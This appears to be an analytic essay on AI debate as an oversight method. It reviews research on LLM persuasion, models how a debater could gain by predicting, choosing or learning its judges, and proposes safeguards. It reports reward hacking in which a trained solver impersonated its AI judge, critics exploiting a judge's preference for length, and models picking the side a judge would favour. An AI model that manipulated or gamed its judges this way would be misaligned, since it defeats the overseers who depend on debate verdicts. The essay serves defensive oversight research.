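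In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) assigned 820 Americans to short written debates on topics such as whether colleges should consider race in admissions. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side against either another person or GPT-4, then a leading OpenAI model. Some opponents of each kind received the participant's age, sex, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

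When GPT-4 had this information, participants who debated it had 82% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than those who debated another person. Without the information, the odds were 21% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Dividing 1.82 by 1.21 gives the effect of personalisation alone, an increase of about 50% in the odds. An increase of that size would raise one side's share of a vote from 50% to 60%.

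This estimate is very uncertain. The reported p-value of 0.04 implies a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 120%. Personalisation made little difference to GPT-4's writing style, as measured by features such as emotional language and pronouns, so any real gain probably came from the choice of arguments. People given the same personal information were, if anything, slightly less persuasive than those without it, perhaps because they had only a few minutes to use it.

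Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found a much smaller gain in three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models and rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after. The researchers tried three kinds of personalisation:

- They gave the model the person's initial opinion and the person's own explanation of it.
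- They trained models on earlier conversations that included this information and nine demographic and political details.
- They used a second model, trained on the same kinds of information, to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person.

On average, personalisation shifted opinion by an extra 0.43 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.64, and no method of personalising added more than one point. By comparison, a model told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinion by 8.3 points, and telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence added another 2.3. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's values, did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive.

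| Comparison | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues: personalised AI against a human | Tailoring and general persuasiveness together | 82% higher odds of agreement |
| Salvi and colleagues: AI with and without personal data | Tailoring | About 50% higher odds |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025): AI with and without personal data | Tailoring | 0.43 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025): factual against basic instructions | General persuasiveness | 2.3 points |

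If opinions in the 2025 experiments had a standard deviation of 25 points, tailoring shifted them by about 0.02 standard deviations. Salvi and colleagues' odds convert to roughly 0.2 standard deviations, ten times as much. The smaller figure deserves more weight because it comes from a far larger sample and several methods. The models in the 2025 experiments also had more useful information than GPT-4 did, since a person's stated reasons for an opinion reveal more than their age and education.

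Other trials have also given mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of this research, describes a small gain from matching political advertisements to people's personalities, but no consistent gain from matching a model's rhetoric to their party. The review argues that it is more useful to ask which method works best than whether personalisation works, because a persuader with personal information can always ignore it. This holds only for an ideal persuader, since a real one may use the information badly, as Salvi and colleagues' human debaters perhaps did. The small gains so far therefore reflect the methods researchers have tried, and a better method might achieve more.

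### Why weak prediction limits tailoring

A simple model shows how the gain from tailoring depends on prediction. Suppose a persuader can choose among several arguments that are equally effective on average. For any one person, each argument works better or worse than average by an amount with standard deviation s, and these amounts are unrelated. If the persuader's predictions of them have a correlation of r with the truth, picking the argument with the best prediction adds

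gain = r × s × m

where m is the average of the highest of that many random draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for two arguments and 1.16 for five.

If s is 5 points, a persuader with perfect predictions would gain 5.8 points by choosing the best of five arguments for each person. At r = 0.2, about what the digital twins achieved in Peng and colleagues' studies, the gain would be 1.2 points. With only two arguments at the same r, it would be 0.6 points, close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025. Nobody has measured s directly, so the match may be a coincidence. But under this formula, a persuader that predicts people's responses poorly gains little from tailoring, even when those responses differ greatly.

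A persuader with enough space can also present all five arguments and let each person respond to the one they find most convincing. This may help explain why the two experiments had different results. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it had to choose what to say. In the 2025 experiments, the models could include dozens of claims in a conversation, so they depended less on predicting which would work.

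Those conversations also let a model without personal data learn about people as they talked. A participant who objected to the cost of a policy, for example, gave the model an objection to answer. The experiments therefore measured the value of having information in advance, not the full value of adapting to a person. A debate judge who reads in silence gives a debater no such feedback, so advance information about that judge could help more than it did in these conversations.

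### Persuasion without a profile

AI systems can now persuade people very effectively with a general approach. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers told the models to persuade by providing information.

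| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

No individual human outperformed the AI average by more than chance would explain. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group of humans. The AI systems also had a statistically significant lead on all ten issues and in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological groups the researchers examined. When an approach works on almost everyone, tailoring it to a personal profile has less to add.

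The advantage seems to come from the amount of information the models could supply. They averaged 294 words per reply and began responding in under a second, whereas the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers restricted the models to similar lengths and speeds, the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The models' lead over debaters who had received further coaching then disappeared, with a margin of error of less than two points.

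False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell when they were hearing more false claims. This is worrying for AI debate, but the participants heard only one side. In a debate, an equally capable opponent could point out the false claims and make as many claims of its own.

The same study tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a canvasser whose company had raised money for the charity. The AI system increased donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by 7 pence. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) that AI persuasion can also change political behaviour, although the methods that best change opinions are not necessarily the ones that best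 produce action.

Most of the change in opinion faded. When the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. Fading matters a lot in an election campaign, but it does little to protect a debate judge, who decides as soon as the arguments end.

### Where AI persuasion fails

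AI systems are much less persuasive when the subject comes up only in passing. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot, then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

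Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or one percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. The covert chatbot tailored its arguments in one basic way, by always arguing against the user's own view, but this did not make up for the lack of a sustained argument. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot make its users sit through an attempt to persuade them.

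Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, sees no evidence that AI persuasion has had the effects outside experiments that the studies would suggest, even though campaigns and intelligence agencies can use these models. One likely reason is that people can ignore a political message or close a chat window. A debate judge has agreed to read the arguments carefully and reach a decision, which is much closer to the open conversation than to the covert one. A single open conversation moved opinion about twice as far as ten unanswered strikes would move a jury's average leaning at r = 0.3, though no opponent was there to argue back.

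## From courtroom to AI debate: estimating a debater's gain

In most persuasion experiments, people hear only one side, but in an AI debate an equally capable opponent answers each argument, which might help the judges see past their own leanings. Knowing those leanings helps a debater only if the leanings still predict the verdict after both sides have spoken.

### Human judges in AI debates

Early experiments tested whether debate helps judges find the right answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), AI debaters argued for different answers to a question about a story that they had read but the judges could not see. More persuasive debaters led judges to more accurate answers, and human judges did better than AI ones. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that training debaters to win also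 made judges more accurate. But the judges had no firm beliefs about stories they had never read, so these experiments could not show whether debate overcomes such beliefs.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a subject on which people do have firm beliefs. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical. Each judge said whether a specific claim about the disease was true, read a three-round debate between two copies of GPT-4o and questioned them, then answered again. Over 448 debates, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single AI adviser, who argued for a randomly chosen answer, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

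The opponent seems to have protected judges from bad arguments. When a lone adviser argued for the wrong answer, about half the judges who had started out right changed their minds. In debates, only 12% to 20% of such judges did, depending on how confident they had been.

Debate improved both groups' accuracy about equally, from 64.2% to 71.1% for judges with mainstream views and from 62.0% to 69.0% for sceptics. The groups were nearly equal before debate began, although Rahman and colleagues suggest that debate may equalise them. A debater wants to know how a judge will vote, and these accuracy figures don't show whether the two groups voted alike, since each could have been wrong about different claims.

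Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, came closer to measuring this. They wrote pairs of general statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments, and specific claims that fitted each statement. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is more likely to believe that US policy in the 1970s merely funded exploratory research than that it restricted an existing market. Participants chose a general statement, then one of two specific claims. They then read a debate about those claims between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The debaters did not know what the judges believed.

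| General belief before the debate | Judges | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| False | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| All | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |

Debate moved both groups towards the truth, though neither group's change is statistically significant on its own. Judges with a false belief moved further, but they also had more room to improve. The gap between the groups narrowed from 42 points to 26, so a judge's general belief still predicted the verdict, but less well than it had predicted the first answer.

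These figures imply that the correlation between general belief and chosen claim fell from 0.42 to 0.26. With only 92 judges, the true value of the second correlation could be between about 0.06 and 0.44. In terms of leanings, 0.26 corresponds to an r of roughly 0.33, similar to that of a good attitude scale in a mock trial. A debater that knew only this one belief could have predicted 63% of the verdicts, compared with a base rate of 58%.

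A judge's first answer to the exact question is a much better clue to their final answer. Three-quarters of the judges in this experiment gave the same answer before and after the debate, as did 74% of Rahman and colleagues' judges. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, 19 of the 23 judges who changed their minds switched from the wrong claim to the right one.

General information about a judge may add little to predictions of how they will decide. Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o each judge's demographic details and beliefs about COVID-19, and had it judge the same claims after debates. It agreed with the person 66.1% of the time with those details and 67.9% without them. But the model may have been poor at using the profiles, as language models often are when they imitate individuals.

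### Debaters trained to win a judge's approval

The debaters in these two experiments did not learn from the verdicts. A developer who used debate for training would reward the winners of thousands of debates, so a debater could gradually learn what its judges like without knowing who they are.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker AI judge as the reward. The judge stayed the same throughout. Without an opponent, the solver learned to exploit the judge, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included comments that impersonated the judge or another participant.

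Adding a critic largely prevented this. The researchers rewarded the critic for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong, which encouraged it to expose the solver's tricks. The judge remained about as good at recognising correct solutions as at the start. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained it directly on the correct answers.

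However, the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials its critiques grew longer, and it won nearly every debate because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved the problem but left less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also describe work by Wells and colleagues in which a critic won debates with spurious objections.

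In these experiments, repeated rewards were enough to fit the debaters' behaviour to the judge's habits, even though no one struck a judge and no debater had a profile of one. A pool of people would be harder to exploit in this way than one AI model, because people's weaknesses differ. But a debater could still learn any weakness that most of them share, such as being impressed by a large number of factual claims.

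Mathematics also gives the critic something definite to find. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helps only when the critic can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* raises the concern that, on questions that are hard to verify, models will become compelling faster than they become accurate. On a question of value, the critic may have no better access to a right answer than the judge.

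### Debates about values

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) reports debates on 145 moral and opinion questions, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military would probably use for mass destruction. The researchers first recorded four models' views, then let the models choose which side to defend. The models seldom argued against their earlier view when they had no information about the judge, but they did so much more often when the researchers described a judge likely to hold the opposite view.

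So these models already used a judge's profile when they could, by choosing the side they expected the judge to favour. The experiment can't show whether this would have worked on a person, because the judge was an AI model that the researchers had told to be objective.

That judge chose the same side in about 85% of the debates on a given question, even though different models argued and took turns defending each side. Carro and colleagues think the judge's prior beliefs played a large part. One side may also often have been much easier to defend, since some questions were very one-sided, such as whether a personal trainer should lie to a client about qualifications.

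None of these experiments combined human judges, questions of value and debaters that knew the judges' views. Until someone runs that experiment, any figure for the gain has to come from a calculation.

### How much selection could add

The formula for strikes multiplies r, the accuracy of a side's predictions, by a number that depends on how freely that side can choose. The table applies it to debate judges, with shifts in standard deviations:

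| Debater's influence over who judges | Multiplier | r = 0.3 | r = 0.57 | r = 0.84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both debaters have equal strikes and the same predictions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One debater strikes 10 of 28; the other has no strikes | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| One debater picks the best of 3 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| One debater picks the best 12 of 1,000 | 2.60 | 0.78 | 1.48 | 2.18 |

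An r of 0.3 is realistic for a debater that knows a few of a judge's relevant attitudes. The two higher values are roughly converted from the accuracy of Murthy and colleagues' three jury consultants (69%) and random forest (82%). Both come from a single mock lawsuit and are probably too high for ordinary judges.

Suppose one judge decides a question on which opinion is evenly divided. Ten unanswered strikes raise the debater's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%, 63% or 69%, depending on r. If the debater can instead choose the judge freely from 1,000 people, the chance rises to 78% even at the lowest r.

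In many debate experiments, both debaters are copies of the same model, so neither should predict judges better than the other, and equal strikes would largely cancel out. Strikes could still increase the majority's share of the judges if the pool divides into two camps, as in Ford's model.

The row for three judges shows why small loopholes matter. If three judges are on duty and a debater can influence which one gets its case, perhaps by finishing earlier or later, it gains more than it would from striking ten people from a pool of 28.

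Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments give an idea of how much a debater might gain from control over a panel. The researchers grouped judges who had read the same debate into panels of three and counted each panel's majority vote. Panels were right 83% of the time when most members held the true general belief and 42% of the time when most held the false one. A debater defending the false claim would therefore have won 17% of the time before the first kind of panel and 58% before the second. There were only 36 panels of each kind, so the 42-point difference has a margin of error of about 20 points.

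### What might make the gain larger than in court

Judges' own attitudes may affect verdicts more in debates about values than in trials. In the experiments on COVID-19 and scientific developments, evidence could draw people with different beliefs towards the same answer. But if a debate is about who should get a scarce treatment, two judges can accept every fact and still disagree. A judge's prior view may then predict the verdict almost as well after the debate as before it.

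Debate judges may also leave a long record. Jurors usually decide one case and go home, whereas a debate judge might decide hundreds of debates. Suppose that any two decisions by the same judge have a correlation of c. The average of n past decisions then predicts the next one with a correlation of

r = c × √n / √(1 + (n − 1) × c)

| Past decisions the debater has seen | r if c = 0.1 | r if c = 0.3 |
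|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.54 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten decisions, and r cannot exceed the square root of c. For unrelated questions, c is probably low, since Penrod found only weak links between jurors' verdicts in different cases. It could be higher for a series of debates about the same moral issue. A debater that also knew which arguments each judge had accepted might do better than this formula allows, because the formula uses only the verdicts.

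Training can also exploit advantages too small for a lawyer to notice. About 400 debates are usually enough to distinguish a 57% chance of winning from a 50% chance, and a training run may include many thousands. Any habit that produces such an advantage would get more reward on average, so training would tend to strengthen it.

### What might make it smaller

An opponent limits the gain from targeting more reliably in AI debate than in court, because developers can give both debaters the same model and the same information. In a lawsuit, one side may have a better lawyer or be the only one with a consultant.

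Information about the judge may do little harm when both debaters have it. Rahman and colleagues ran debates before AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs. These judges were right 78.5% of the time when both debaters knew the judge's profile and 77.3% when neither did. The experiment did not test the more worrying case, in which only one debater knows the profile.

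Debate organisers can also withhold information that a court has to reveal. Lawyers need to question prospective jurors to find out who is biased, and in the process they learn what they need to decide whom to strike. A debater doesn't need to know a judge's name, background or past decisions, and has no right to object to a judge. Organisers can screen judges for conflicts of interest themselves.

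### How far the court record carries over

Carro and colleagues open their 2026 paper with a trial lawyers' maxim, "The case is won or lost in jury selection." Court studies do not support a claim that strong, but the modest results of jury consultants do not show that an AI debater could gain little from targeting its judges.

In court, brief questioning and guarded answers keep r low, and limits on strikes keep the multiplier low. The court record therefore shows what weak prediction achieves under tight limits. It sets no upper bound on what a better predictor, or the same predictor under looser rules, could achieve.

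People may be so unpredictable that r would stay low however good the predictor was. That seems unlikely for settled opinions, which Park and colleagues' best model predicted almost as accurately as people repeated their own answers. It is more plausible for reactions to something new, which digital twins predicted poorly.

Poor information also limits how well any predictor can do. An AI debater with only a lawyer's questionnaire and a few minutes of answers might predict little better than the regressions in mock trials did. The experience of jury consultants is a fair guide in that case, but not when a debater has information that lawyers lack, such as a judge's past decisions or a detailed record of the judge's opinions on related questions.

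As in jury selection, the selection rules probably matter more than how accurately a debater predicts judges. Raising r from 0.3 to 0.84 would increase the gain less than replacing ten unanswered strikes with a free choice from 1,000 people. Organisers can't easily control a debater's accuracy, but they can set the multiplier to zero by giving debaters no influence over who judges.

That would leave tailoring, and the court record contains little evidence about it. The gains in persuasion experiments have mostly been small, but a debater trained on a particular judge's decisions might gain more.

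### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to assign judges at random and give debaters no way to affect the draw. A debater should not be able to strike judges, choose when its case goes to a judge, withdraw after learning who the judge is, or ask for a second judge when it loses. Organisers should also assign the sides, since models that were free to choose in Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiment tended to pick the side they expected the judge to favour.

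Drawing the judge after the debaters have finished would also prevent them from tailoring their arguments to that person. Carro and colleagues used finished debates in their 2026 experiments, so the debaters could not react to their readers. But judges in this setup cannot ask questions, which Rahman and colleagues' judges could do. If questions are important, a neutral person or program could reword them to remove clues about the judge's views.

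Hiding judges' identities makes their decisions harder to predict, but American school debate often does the opposite. The host of *Can you still have a debate in high school debate?*, a podcast episode from the free-speech organisation FIRE, describes judges who publish statements of how they decide, such as "I will listen to conservative-leaning arguments, but be careful". These statements help students prepare for their audience, but they would also let an AI debater predict a judge's decisions without any effort. Removing names is not enough if a debater can still tell which decisions came from the same judge, so organisers should hide that too.

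Replacing judges limits how much a debater can learn about any one person. The first ten decisions can reveal most of what a judge's full record would, so organisers would need to replace judges often or also hide which judge made each decision. They could keep a separate group of judges whose verdicts never affect training. If a debater wins more often before the regular judges than before this group, it has probably learned the regular judges' habits. New judges do not help with weaknesses that nearly everyone shares. Those weaknesses call for limits on the debaters, such as Kenton and colleagues' word limit.

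Using a panel of judges can reduce the effect of one person's leaning. *Cognitive Science*, part of a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, suggests pooling several people's judgments and giving more weight to confident ones. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments, reading a debate raised the accuracy of three-person panels from 43% to 63% by majority vote, and from 46% to 65% when votes were weighted by confidence. Letting judges discuss the debate made them more confident but not more accurate, so independent votes seem preferable.

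A panel cannot average out a leaning that all its members share, so organisers should draw judges at random from a varied pool. Disagreement among the judges does not prove that the panel is fair. Dewan, in *When Consensus Acquits*, distinguishes forcing a court to agree from packing it with favourable members. Unanimity may be a sign of force, but a packed court can deliver the desired verdict while a minority openly dissents.

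Finally, organisers should routinely check how well judges' traits and prior views predict their verdicts. They could collect this information before each debate, keep it from the debaters, and test whether it predicts new verdicts better than the base rate alone. About 115 verdicts give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.26, and about 460 give the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.13.

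On a question of value, such a correlation is not necessarily a fault, because people with different values may reasonably reach different verdicts. A correlation that grows during training would be more worrying. Organisers can also look for specific weaknesses by switching an advantage from one side to the other and checking whether the winner changes, as researchers are doing in *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate*.

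A direct test of targeting would use two copies of the same debater, assign their sides at random and show only one of them the judge's profile. If the profile is useless, the informed copy should win half the debates. If the profile raises that copy's win rate to 57%, about 400 debates would usually be enough to detect the advantage.
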